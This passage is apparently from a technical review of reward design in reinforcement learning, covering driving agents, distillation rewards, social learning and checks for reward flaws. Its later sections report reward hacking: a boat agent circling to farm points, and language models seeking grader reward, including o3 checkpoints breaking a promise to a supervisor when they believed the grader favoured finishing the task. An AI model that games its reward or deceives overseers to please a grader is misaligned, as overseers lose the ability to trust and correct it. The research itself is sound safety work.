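Sisask and colleagues' tests of traffic rules fit this explanation quite well. In 63 encounters between a car on a main road and one on a side road with a stop line, the agents never collided. But the car on the side road gave way only 41% of the time, no better than chance, and hiding the stop lines changed who gave way in just one encounter. The agents had learned to avoid each other but had not learned the human rule for who goes first, which no reward term covered.

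Other good driving habits appeared without reward terms of their own. In 127 of 128 tests, the car moved into the correct lane before turning. It gave way to 85% of pedestrians who were already crossing, mostly by passing behind them, but to only 39% of those waiting at the kerb. Those at the kerb were not yet obstacles, so stopping for them was a courtesy that delayed the car.

More self-play doesn't necessarily teach human customs, because the agents only need to agree with each other. *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026) trained drivers for 100 billion agent steps with two rewards. One covered only goals, collisions and staying on the road, and the other added comfort and lane terms. The paper found that scale alone didn't close the gap between how well the agents drove among copies of themselves and how well they drove among cars controlled by a standard traffic model. It points to Gigaflow's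 varied reward weights as an effective remedy, since they expose each agent to many styles of driving.

Physics doesn't fully determine the gait in the walking experiments either, since the same reward can lead to walking or to two-footed jumping. But Fu and colleagues' robot trotted at high speed when another gait would have used less energy, and Choi and colleagues found a gait that used less energy and that ordinary training had missed. In both cases, the lower-energy gait earned more under the existing reward, so better training could find it. In the junction example, the human rule earns exactly the same reward as its opposite, so better training can't help, and the designer needs another reward term or some human data.

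Human-like behaviour sometimes earns less reward. Cornelisse and colleagues' agents took an average of 38 steps to finish an episode when trained without human data and 64 when trained with it. They point out that discounting favours the quickest arrival, while people are usually content to arrive on time. With a discount factor of 0.99, taking 64 steps instead of 38 would reduce the value of arriving by 23%, so further training on the same reward would favour the faster, less human-like driver.

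Much of the benefit of the half-hour of recorded human driving may also have come from correcting the agents' pace. Agents trained without the recordings were on average 13.3 metres ahead of or behind the human driver's position, but only 2.4 metres to one side. With the recordings, these errors fell to 5.6 and 1.3 metres. The agents had mostly been taking human-like routes too fast, so a reward term for comfort or a reasonable speed might have prevented some of the collisions without any recordings.

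## Rewards under which copying another policy pays

Some rewards make copying another policy an agent's best strategy, even without recorded demonstrations. This can happen when the reward comes from another model's probabilities, or when following a nearby skilled agent earns more reward than exploring alone.

### The log-probability of an action as a shaped reward

In entropy-regularised learning, an agent maximises its rewards plus a bonus for varying its choices. The bonus on each step is a weight α times the policy's entropy in that state, which is the average of −log π(a|s) over actions drawn from the policy. Entropy is 0 for a policy that always picks the same action and 0.693 for one that picks between two actions with equal probability.

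Let Q(s, a) be the most the agent can expect after taking action a, including later entropy bonuses. With α = 1, the value of a state and the best policy are

V(s) = log Σ exp(Q(s, a))

π\*(a|s) = exp(Q(s, a) − V(s))

where the sum is over all actions. Taking the logarithm of the second line gives log π\*(a|s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Since Q(s, a) is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state,

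log π\*(a|s) = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

The right-hand side is the task's reward plus a potential-based shaping reward, with the optimal value as the potential. If the next state is random, V(s′) becomes an average over the possible next states. For other entropy weights, the left-hand side becomes α log π\*. *Provably Efficient Policy-Reward Co-Pretraining for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) derives the undiscounted version for tasks with a fixed number of steps.

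Suppose a state has two actions that both end the episode, with rewards of log 4 (about 1.386) and 0. Then V = log(4 + 1) = 1.609, and the best policy picks the first action with probability 4/5 = 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. The shaped rewards are 1.386 − 1.609 = −0.223 and 0 − 1.609 = −1.609, which are log 0.8 and log 0.2.

The table shows what a new agent earns if it receives these shaped rewards and the entropy bonus.

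| Probability of the first action | Average shaped reward | Entropy | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.916 | 0.693 | −0.223 |
| 0.8 | −0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.223 | 0 | −0.223 |

The total is minus the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence of the agent's policy from π\*, which measures how much the two policies differ and is 0 only when they are identical. The agent therefore gets the highest total by copying π\*'s probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 exactly. Always picking the better action gives no higher a total than choosing by coin toss.

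In a longer task, the best possible total from every state is also 0, so an agent that can match π\* everywhere gains nothing by looking ahead. A task of 1,000 steps becomes 1,000 separate copying problems, and a discount factor of 0 is enough. But computing V requires solving the task first, so the difficulty moves from learning the policy to obtaining the reward.

### Without the entropy term

If the agent has no entropy bonus and the potential is the ordinary optimal value, the shaped reward is the action's ordinary advantage. In the example, V is 1.386 and the two actions have shaped rewards of 0 and −1.386. The agent can still decide one step at a time, but it learns to always pick the first action, so there is no 0.8 and 0.2 mixture to copy. If two actions tie for best, any mixture of them earns the same reward.

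As the entropy weight α decreases, one case changes smoothly into the other. At α = 0.1, the second action has a probability of about one in a million, and its α log π\* is again −1.386.

Neither result holds if the reward is log π\* but the agent has no entropy bonus. By the potential theorem, the best policy is then the one that maximises the task's original rewards, and the agent must again look ahead to find it.

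The identity also depends on how the expert randomises its choices. Skalse and colleagues define a similar policy whose probabilities come from the ordinary advantages, which don't count later entropy. Its log-probabilities include an extra penalty in each state, which is larger where several actions are almost equally good. These penalties don't cancel over an episode, so the log-probabilities are not a shaped version of the task's reward.

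Xu and colleagues apply the identity to adversarial imitation methods such as GAIL. They fit a policy to an expert's recorded actions, then use its log-probabilities as the initial reward for adversarial training. This sped up learning on eight tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, with three runs each. Starting from the fitted policy but with a random reward helped little, because the random reward soon degraded the policy.

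### Penalties for departing from a reference model

Developers who train language models with reinforcement learning often add a penalty for departing from a reference model, usually the model before this training. The penalty for each token is β × (log π − log π_ref), where π and π_ref are the probabilities that the trained model and the reference give it. Averaged over the trained model's answers, the total penalty is β times the KL divergence from the reference. The entropy bonus is, apart from a constant, the special case in which the reference picks every action equally often.

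For a question x and a complete answer y, the best policy is

π\*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose there are only two possible answers, and the reference model usually gives the wrong one.

| Answer | Reward | Reference | Best policy, β = 1 | Best policy, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 0.8 | 0.595 | 0.0002 |
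| Right | 1 | 0.2 | 0.405 | 0.9998 |

At β = 1, a reward of 1 multiplies the odds of the right answer by only 2.7, so the best policy is still wrong about 60% of the time. At β = 0.1, the same reward multiplies the odds by about 22,000. An answer that the reference model would never give keeps a probability of zero, whatever its reward.

The formula applies to complete answers, and the best probability for a single token depends on all the answers that could follow. If both answers start with the same words, the best policy changes the probabilities only where the answers diverge.

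The larger β is, the more the agent learns to imitate the reference policy rather than maximise the reward. The self-play drivers that used half an hour of human recordings were trained with this kind of penalty, and their reference policy was one that imitated people.

### A teacher that scores every token

If a good model already exists, its log-probabilities can serve as the per-step reward. In on-policy distillation, a student model writes an answer and a teacher model calculates how likely it would have been to write each token in the same place. The token then earns

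log π_teacher − log π_student

If the teacher assigns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 to two possible tokens and the student assigns 0.5 to each, the rewards for those tokens are 0.470 and −0.916. The student's average reward is −0.223, the same as the coin-tosser's total in the two-action example, because both equal the negative KL divergence of the agent's policy from the policy it is rewarded for copying.

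In October 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* described a simple version with a discount factor of 0, so each token earns credit only for its own score. The lab found no benefit from higher discount factors. In one example, a student model treats a question about ice cubes in a frying pan as pure arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The tokens that begin the wrong line of reasoning get large penalties, but the wrong final answer gets almost no penalty because it follows predictably from the text before it.

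The Qwen team's published figures, which the lab cites, compare this method with reinforcement learning after similar initial fine-tuning.

| Measure | No further training | Reinforcement learning | On-policy distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 55.0% | 67.6% | 74.4% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 55.6% | 61.3% | 63.3% |
| GPU hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Thinking Machines Lab's run raised a model's score on AIME 2024 from 60% to 70% in about 150 updates. The lab estimates that reaching 70% by fine-tuning on more of a teacher's answers would have taken 9 to 30 times as much computation, but it extrapolated the amount needed for fine-tuning.

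In a more controlled experiment, the lab trained a base model with reinforcement learning for 70 updates, then used the result as a teacher for the original base model. The student caught up in fewer than 10 updates, with an estimated 50 to 100 times less computation. Producing the teacher still took the first 70 updates, so distillation saves computation overall when a suitable teacher already exists or can train several students.

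### What the student copies

The lab calls this reward "unhackable" in the sense that a high score always means behaviour to which the teacher assigns high probability, though that behaviour may not be good. In *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, Li, Zuo and colleagues (2026) took a 1.5B model that had improved through reinforcement learning and used its own earlier version as the teacher. The model lost almost exactly what it had gained. Its performance fell to the same level with a 7B teacher from the same family, even though that teacher scored slightly higher than the student on the tests.

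In the opposite direction, the earlier 1.5B model closed more than 80% of the gap to its improved version when that version was its teacher, but it gained nothing from the 7B teacher. Li and colleagues conclude that a useful teacher must reason similarly to the student and have learned something the student hasn't. The 7B teacher's scores separated right answers from wrong ones about as well as the successful teacher's did, so a reward can be informative overall and still fail to improve the policy.

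Long answers are a particular problem because the teacher has to judge text unlike what it would have written. Li and colleagues cut off student attempts of more than 16,000 tokens at various points and let the teacher finish them. The teacher's continuations were 37 percentage points more accurate than the student's after 1,000 tokens, but the difference fell to 2 points after 16,000. These attempts were unusually long, so the decline may be less steep elsewhere. But training also worked best when answers were limited to 3,000 or 7,000 tokens, and became unstable at limits of 10,000 and 15,000. At 15,000, the instability started at the end of the answers and spread towards the beginning.

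*Learning beyond Teacher* (Yang, Liu et al., 2026) shows that on-policy distillation is equivalent to using log(π_teacher/π_ref) as the reward, with a penalty of β = 1 for departing from the reference policy. The best policy under this reward is the teacher's, because π_ref cancels out of the formula. Doubling the reward makes the student go beyond the teacher by exaggerating the difference between teacher and reference. If the reference gives an action a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.8, the best policy then gives it 0.94.

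Yang and colleagues tested this with several specialist teachers, made by applying reinforcement learning to one model in different domains, and distilled them all back into the original model. With extra weight on the reward, the student consistently outperformed every specialist, which no other method they tried achieved.

### The same model with more information

Self-distillation needs no stronger model. The teacher is the student itself, or a recent copy, with something extra in its input. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, use feedback from the environment, such as an error message or a failed test, and a successful attempt at the same problem if the model has made one. The model doesn't write a new answer. It recalculates the probability of every token in its first attempt with the feedback in view, and each token's advantage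 is

log π(token | question, feedback) − log π(token | question)

In the paper's example, the model writes a program that lists the numbers from 1 to n, and the feedback is "Don't include n." Given this feedback, the model assigns a lower probability than before to the part of the program that sets the end of the list, and about the same probability to most of the rest. GRPO would have penalized every token equally.

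With Qwen3-8B, this method solved 48.8% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench v6, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO and 27.9% before training. It matched GRPO's final score with a quarter as many attempts. Averaging the advantages into one number per attempt still beat GRPO, so part of the gain comes from the information in the feedback and part from assigning credit more finely within each attempt.

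The gains varied more on science questions and tool use, where the only feedback was the model's own successful attempts. Average accuracy was 70.2%, compared with 66.6% for GRPO. Most of the difference came from one of the ten combinations of model and subject, Olmo3-7B on chemistry (80.0% against 56.7%), and GRPO did better on three. The method also did worse than GRPO with Qwen2.5-1.5B, probably because a weak model can't make much use of feedback. Stable training depends on the teacher changing slowly. When the teacher was always the latest version of the student, training eventually broke down.

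*Self-Distilled Reasoner* (2026) puts a reference solution in the teacher's input, which can give the student a target it cannot match. Suppose a problem has two equally good first steps, and the teacher assigns probability 0.9 to whichever one appears in its solution. The student sees only the problem, so the best it can do is match the teacher's average over the possible solutions, which is 0.5 for each step. *OGLS-SD* (2026) argues that the ideal target is this average, rather than the probabilities from a teacher with one particular solution.

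Giving the teacher the solution may also matter less than it seems. *Privileged Information Does Not Guarantee Privileged Guidance* (2026) used teachers in thinking mode to train students that answer without thinking mode. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters improved whether or not the teacher had the solution.

For agents that use tools, *Environmental Feedback Modeling Matters* (2026) gives the teacher the observed result of each action and has it score that action again, so the agent can learn from an action that failed.

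### Imitation without recordings

On-policy distillation is a form of imitation in which the student copies a policy instead of demonstrations. The student trains only on text it wrote itself, so it doesn't need a recording of an expert doing the task. At each point in that text, the teacher's probabilities show what it would have written and how likely the alternatives were, which is more information than a single recording contains.

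In practice, training on demonstrations often comes before the on-policy stage. The Qwen team and Thinking Machines Lab both first fine-tuned their students on other models' answers. The method in *Self-Distilled Reasoner* requires a demonstration, the reference solution, which is given only to the teacher. Hübotter and colleagues' method has the strongest claim to work without demonstrations, because the feedback comes from the environment and the model generates the solutions itself.

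### When following a neighbour earns more

An agent can also learn to copy others when its reward doesn't depend on resembling them. In *Social learning spontaneously emerges by searching optimal heuristics with deep reinforcement learning* (Ha and Jeong, 2022), an agent trained only to maximise payoff in a cooperative game learned to copy neighbours that were doing well.

In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2020) studied when agents benefit from copying another policy. Their agents moved around a grid with three identical goal tiles, which they had to visit repeatedly in a hidden order. The first tile and each later tile in the right order gave a reward of 1, and a wrong tile gave −1.5. Two experts shared the grid, and every agent changed colour as it earned rewards, so its success was visible.

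After the first tile, guessing between the other two earns an average of 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 1.5 = −0.25, where 1.5 is the penalty for a wrong guess. A beginner that can't yet learn from its mistakes therefore does best to stop after one tile, while following an expert earns 1 per tile. Without the penalty, a guess earns 0.5 on average. Consistent with this, agents trained without the penalty learned the task by themselves and didn't come to rely on the experts.

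Even with the penalty and experts present, agents trained with ordinary PPO didn't learn to follow the experts and stopped after the first tile in every run. An agent that earns no reward from watching an expert gets no training signal for recognising what the expert is doing. Ndousse and colleagues therefore also trained the agents to predict the next image they would see. Most of these agents eventually outperformed the experts, although some runs failed completely. The successful agents waited while an expert found the order and took the penalties, then followed the expert. Agents trained the same way without experts did much worse.

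The skill also transferred to new experts. In a maze they had never seen, the agents followed an expert that knew the way, and they did much better than agents trained by copying recorded actions.

The agents' ability to solve the task without experts depended on their training. One agent that always trained with experts could at first solve the task alone, but after about 500,000 episodes it depended on them and no longer explored when they were absent. When Ndousse and colleagues removed the experts from 75% of its later episodes, the agent remained able to solve the task both with experts and without them. It did better alone than agents that had always trained alone, though this result comes from a single run.

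### Remembering after the expert leaves

In *Learning few-shot imitation as cultural transmission*, Bhoopchand, Brownfield and colleagues (2023) extended the task to a simulated 3D world with hills and obstacles. The agent earned 1 for each correct goal and lost 1 for each wrong one. During training, the experts were scripted programs that appeared and disappeared during an episode.

Bhoopchand and colleagues measured how much an agent depended on an expert by scoring it alone, with the expert present for the whole episode, and with the expert present for only the first half. They averaged the two improvements over the agent's score alone and divided by the expert's score. An agent that only follows the expert gets (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.75, one that also remembers the route gets 1, and one that never needs the expert gets 0.

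In a simple world with four goals, the agent passed through all of these stages. It learned to follow the expert, then to remember the route after the expert left, and finally to find the order by experiment. In this last stage, the measure fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising. An agent that trained without experts never reached this stage and learned to avoid the goals altogether.

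Removing either the agent's memory or its second training objective, predicting the expert's position, also reduced the score to zero. Agents that trained with an expert always present could follow it but not remember what it did. In more complex worlds, the training also had to become harder gradually.

The best agent could continue a route for several times as long as the demonstration had lasted. It could do this even with a route demonstrated by a person, although it had trained without human data. The only human expert was a member of the research team. In another test of 1,000 trials, each route had two equally rewarding directions, and every circuit the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

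The agent also copied mistakes. When the expert visited the goals in the wrong order, the agent followed and kept to that order after the expert left, even though this lost reward. In training, the experts had almost always been right, so the agent had no reason to learn when to stop copying one. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest training with experts that vary in quality and goals.

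## Checking what the agent has learned from its rewards

Bhoopchand and colleagues tested how far their agent relied on its expert by giving it an expert that made mistakes. Flaws in a reward also tend to stay hidden until someone looks for them, because a high return shows only that the agent has found behaviour that the reward function scores highly. The table lists useful checks in the order a designer would make them, and the first three need no training.

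| Stage | Check | What it detects |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Write down the rewards, discount, endings and step length | Returns that nobody can calculate |
| Before training | Rank a few good and bad episodes by their return | Rewards that favour the wrong result |
| Before training | Add up the rewards for every loop and exit | Incentives to stall or quit |
| During training | Plot each reward term, episode length and repeated actions | Step rewards that rise without success |
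| After training | Measure the outcome with a separate test | Exploits of the reward's own checker |
| After training | Train further without the shaping terms | Shaping that changed the best policy |
| After training | Change the task so that the step reward and the goal disagree | Habits that matched the goal only in training |
| After training, for language models | Change what the model believes its grader rewards | Reward-seeking |

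### Ranking episodes by hand

*Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) looked closely at ten papers on driving agents. Only one thoroughly described the reward, the discount factor, the conditions for ending an episode and the length of a time step. A reader needs all four to work out how much reward an agent gets in an episode.

A designer can check the rewards by comparing their totals for episodes that are easy to rank from best to worst. The driving paper uses a successful trip, a car that never moves and a trip that ends in a crash. Suppose a car earns 1 for every 10 metres of a one-kilometre trip and loses 50 for a crash, with no discounting. Arriving safely earns 100 and staying parked earns 0, but crashing after 900 metres earns 90 − 50 = 40. A late crash therefore scores higher than staying parked. A penalty above 90 corrects this comparison, but a crash near the end of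 a ten-kilometre trip would need a penalty of nearly 1,000.

Getting the order right still leaves the question of how much risk the reward tolerates. Suppose the crash penalty is 150 and crashes happen halfway on average, so a crash earns 50 − 150 = −100. Driving beats staying parked once the probability of arriving safely exceeds

p = (R_parked − R_crash) / (R_arrive − R_crash) = 100/200 = 0.5

An agent that crashes on 49% of its trips would still earn more reward by driving than by staying parked. If the designer wants driving to earn more only when fewer than one trip in 1,000 ends in a crash, the crash penalty has to be about 100,000. An agent early in training would then learn to stay parked, so the designer may prefer to raise the penalty as the agent improves.

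A policy produces a mixture of good and bad episodes, so it helps to rank sets of episodes as well as individual ones. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) introduces a score for how closely the ranking a reward gives to sets of episodes matches a person's ranking. The score can mislead if the person's stated preferences don't reflect what they want.

### Loops that pay and exits that are cheap

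If an agent repeats a k-step loop forever and receives a reward of L at the start of each round, its discounted return is L/(1 − γᵏ). Few designers would notice a reward of 0.05 in a list, but an agent that receives it every ten steps gets a return of about 5 at a discount factor of γ = 0.999, five times a reward of 1 for finishing the task.

To check the exits, the designer lists everything that can end an episode, including failures, time limits and any command the agent can use to stop. Each exit should give a lower return than the agent would average by attempting the full task at its current success rate. The current rate matters because, as in the pit example, a beginner may get a higher return by quitting even when a skilled agent wouldn't.

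The designer can uncover unforeseen problems by running a few crude policies, such as ones that do nothing, repeat a single action, act at random or quit at once. If any of them earns nearly as much as a successful episode, the reward needs changing. The designer can also train an agent briefly without the outcome reward to see what the step rewards encourage.

### What trial and error does to a reward

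Designers often adjust a reward until the agent behaves well. Researchers behind eight publications described their reward design for the driving paper, and all eight publications had involved some form of trial and error. The researchers chose several terms, trained an agent, and changed the terms or their weights until they were satisfied.

Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) studied this habit in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*. They asked reinforcement learning experts to design rewards for a small grid world where an agent needs food and water and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. The true measure of success was the time the agent spent not hungry. The experts set a reward for each combination of hunger and thirst states, trained agents and revised their choices.

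As noted earlier, this study found that most experts rank states from best to worst and overlook how rewards add up. Some of the resulting rewards described the wrong task. The study and a separate set of computational experiments also found overfitting, in which a reward suits one learning algorithm and its settings but works less well with others.

An overfitted reward can fail when someone reuses it with a different algorithm or different settings. In Müller and Kudenko's grid experiments, for example, the same potential worked or failed depending on the agent's starting estimates. Overfitting also makes comparisons between algorithms unfair, since the algorithm used to tune the reward has an advantage. Before settling on a reward, a designer should therefore test it with at least one other algorithm or group of settings, on tasks not used for tuning.

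### When a language model writes the reward

Language models can now do this trial and error. In a method called Eureka, a model writes several reward functions as code, a simulator trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best one using success rates and statistics for each reward term.

A success rate may not show how the agent succeeded. In *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning*, Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated humanoid to walk to a package, stand behind it, keep in contact with it and push it to a target. Trained with Eureka's reward, the humanoid threw the package instead. The package reached the target, so Eureka's numerical feedback did not indicate that the reward needed changing.

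Lee and colleagues' own method, RDA, adds a vision-language model that evaluates recordings of the agent. RDA first splits the instruction into subtasks and writes a reward term for each. After training, the vision-language model scores each subtask from 0 to 1 and explains the score, for example that the humanoid kept throwing the package "instead of gently pushing it". RDA then revises both the reward code and the subtasks, so "push the package" becomes "push the package gently".

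On 12 tabletop tasks, Eureka and RDA both outperformed human-designed rewards and mostly followed the instructions, but only RDA solved the hardest task, plugging in a charger. On four longer humanoid tasks, RDA followed the instructions better than Eureka, but its success rate was sometimes lower. GPT-4.1 judged how well the finished policies followed instructions. This favours a method that selects rewards using similar judgements, so human ratings would be stronger evidence.

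Qian, Diaz and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write two rewards for long tasks, one for choosing the next subtask given the previous one and one for how to carry it out (*Hierarchical Reward Design from Language*). Suppose a hospital robot should move slowly when carrying soup and quickly when fetching an empty tray, but its state doesn't record which errand it is on. A reward that depends only on state and action must score the same speed equally on both trips, while one that also depends on the current subtask can score it differently. Qian and colleagues prove that two-level rewards can express more than a single reward, and report that agents trained with them followed instructions better. The split also helps with checking, because a person can rank the order of subtasks separately from how the agent performs them.

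### Plotting the reward terms

*Faulty Reward Functions in the Wild* (Clark and Amodei, 2016) describes an OpenAI boat-racing agent that is a good example of what to look for during training. The game, CoastRunners, gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, yet scored 20% more on average than human players.

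A plot of races finished would have shown that something was wrong, even though a plot of the total score would have looked like excellent progress. The ranking test could have revealed the problem even earlier. Suppose a full race passes 30 targets worth one point each. Circling, at three points a round, earns as much after ten rounds and more with every round after that. If each target counted only once per episode, or if the boat earned points for its position along the course using the potential-based form, circling would gain nothing further.

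The main warning sign is a step reward that rises while task success stays flat. Episode length often shows which problem is responsible. Totals per episode are better to plot than averages per step, because an average can hide a bonus that the agent collects over more steps.

| Reward per episode | Task success | Episode length | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step rewards rise | Flat | Rises towards the limit | Stalling, looping or padding |
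| Total rises | Flat or falls | Falls | Quitting to avoid step penalties |
| Step rewards fall | Rises | Falls | A good route that misses the checkpoints |
| Step rewards rise | Flat at first | Varies | Possibly normal early progress |

The designer can distinguish normal progress from an exploit by calculating how much step reward a successful episode earns. An agent that is still learning should usually earn less than this. One that earns more without finishing, as the boat did, is almost certainly exploiting the reward. The share of actions or states that recur within an episode is another clue. Counting near-identical steps, for example, would reveal the padded solutions that exploited step scorers. In any of these cases, watching several episodes before changing the weights is worthwhile, because different problems can produce the same curve.

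### Testing the outcome alone

A trained policy doesn't need rewards to act, so leaving the shaping terms out of a test changes only what the test measures. The designer should report how often the agent completes the task, using a check not used in training, such as a hidden set of tests for a coding agent. If the reward and the final evaluation use the same checker, an agent that exploits the checker will score high on both.

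The designer can test whether the shaping terms changed the agent's behaviour by continuing training with the outcome reward alone. If success improves or the agent finds a shorter route, the shaping was probably holding it back, although the extra training may also have helped. To separate the two effects, the designer can train a second copy for the same number of updates with the shaping terms still in place. Retraining from scratch with one term removed at a time takes longer, but shows which term is responsible. For tasks that the agent can end early, it is also useful to compare the agent with one trained on a constant step reward, which is similar to the uninformative controls for imitation methods.

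### Changing the task

A correct reward doesn't guarantee that the agent has learned the intended goal. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end. No check of the reward before training would have found a fault, because the reward was for collecting the coin. But during training, running to the right-hand end earned the same reward as seeking the coin.

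Designers can test for this by separating things that always occurred together in training. If a robot earned rewards for moving towards a door and the goal was always behind that door, they can move the goal. For the self-driving car that avoided a red-light penalty by driving round the stop line, they could extend the line across both lanes. The agent must be able to observe the change, and the new task should need only skills it already has. Otherwise the agent may fail because it is confused or incapable, and designers can infer little about what it had learned to pursue.

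*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) explains why a reward can fail in new situations. A designer writes a reward with particular situations in mind, so it is good evidence of what they want in those situations but weak evidence elsewhere. For example, a delivery robot's reward written for maps with only grass and gravel gives no useful guidance about ice. The paper's method infers which goals could have led the designer to write the reward, then plans cautiously where those goals conflict.

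Easier tests can sometimes reveal more about a reward's faults than harder ones. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) describes a method that chooses which driving situations to show a designer next. In simulations, it led to better rewards than choosing situations at random or by difficulty. One useful test was a fairly empty road with two other vehicles, where a faulty reward made the car crash.

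### Does the model act on what it thinks the grader wants?

A language model may learn that its work is scored by a process, called a grader, and begin to act on what it believes the grader rewards. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls this reward-seeking. It differs from reward hacking, which is a way of earning reward. A model can learn a single trick, such as skipping difficult tests, without generally acting on beliefs about what its grader rewards.

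If the grader and the developers want the same thing, a reward-seeking model and a well-intentioned one behave identically. Højmark and colleagues, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore changed what models believed. They fine-tuned two copies of a model on thousands of invented articles, memos and other documents. For one copy, the documents described a grader that prefers one style of code and users who prefer another. For the second copy, the preferences were the other way round. The measure of reward-seeking is the difference

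(rate of style f when the grader prefers f) − (rate of style f when the users prefer f)

The documents described only what each party wanted, not how models behaved, so a model had no example to copy. Giving the grader and users opposite preferences also matters, because a model that learns only that the grader likes a style may adopt it after inferring that users like it too.

Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three models they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. The method usually identified the right party, but on three of four coding tests the model trained to please users slightly favoured the grader over them.

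The researchers then tested four checkpoints from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later checkpoints sided more with the grader, while their preferences between the other parties changed comparatively little. The trend was strong on two of the four main tests and mixed on the others.

In one experiment, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to complete its task. The documents said either that the grader rewards finishing the task and OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, or that the grader rewards honesty and the leadership wants the task finished.

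| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The change in belief roughly doubled the odds of breaking the promise at the early checkpoint and multiplied them by 68 at the late one. The late checkpoint's 87% was close to its rate before any fine-tuning, so it hadn't learned to break promises from the documents about finishing the task. It mostly stopped breaking them when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty.

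The o3 results come from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, and didn't find the effect. Olmo's training may not produce it. But Højmark and colleagues had to revise their documents many times to get reliable results, and they warn that a poor set-up can also cause a negative result.

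None of these experiments compared per-step rewards with outcome rewards. However, Højmark and colleagues tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to reward hack by rewarding accepted code without supervising the steps. One shifted towards the grader's preferred style by an average of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. The other shifted by 15 points, compared with 2. Strong reward-seeking therefore doesn't require step rewards. Step rewards could make it more likely by giving a model more feedback about what its scorer rewards, or less likely by penalising steps in which the model edits a test file.

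### Why reward-seeking might spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. It predicts that, with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work in many environments, such as seeking reward. Similarly, in an earlier toy model, *Physics of RL*, enough variety in training could make reward-seeking dominant even when it started out rarer.

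Training in varied environments could favour habits that work everywhere over habits that work in only one. Suppose training makes 1,000 updates spread evenly over 100 environments, and each update multiplies the odds of a habit by 1.01 if the habit is useful in that environment. A habit that works in only one environment is reinforced ten times, which raises its odds by about 10%, while one that works everywhere is reinforced 1,000 times, which multiplies its odds by about 21,000. The difference would usually be smaller in practice, because real habits often transfer between similar environments.

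*Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) describes the spread of traits with the Price equation, which comes from evolutionary biology. In its simplest form, if each kind of attempt becomes more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share of attempts with a trait changes by

covariance of the trait and the reward / average reward

Suppose 10% of attempts mention the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time, compared with 40% for the rest. The average reward is 0.42, and the covariance between mentioning the grader and reward is 0.018. Dividing the covariance by the average reward gives 0.043, so the share of attempts that mention the grader rises from 10% to 14.3%. A trait can spread this way without causing success. In a small simulated policy trained with GRPO, the reward depended on the quality of each action, and a trait that was merely correlated with quality still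 spread. The equation tracked the changes closely.

These results concern rewards in general, so they don't establish whether per-step rewards encourage reward-seeking. But a behaviour's covariance with the total reward is the sum of its covariances with the step rewards and the outcome reward, so designers could use ordinary training logs to measure how much each contributes. In the example, suppose attempts that mention the grader collect 0.5 in step rewards on average, while the others collect 0.2. The covariance with the step rewards is then 0.1 × 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.027, compared with 0.018 for the outcome, so the step rewards would account for 60% of the pressure towards mentioning the grader.
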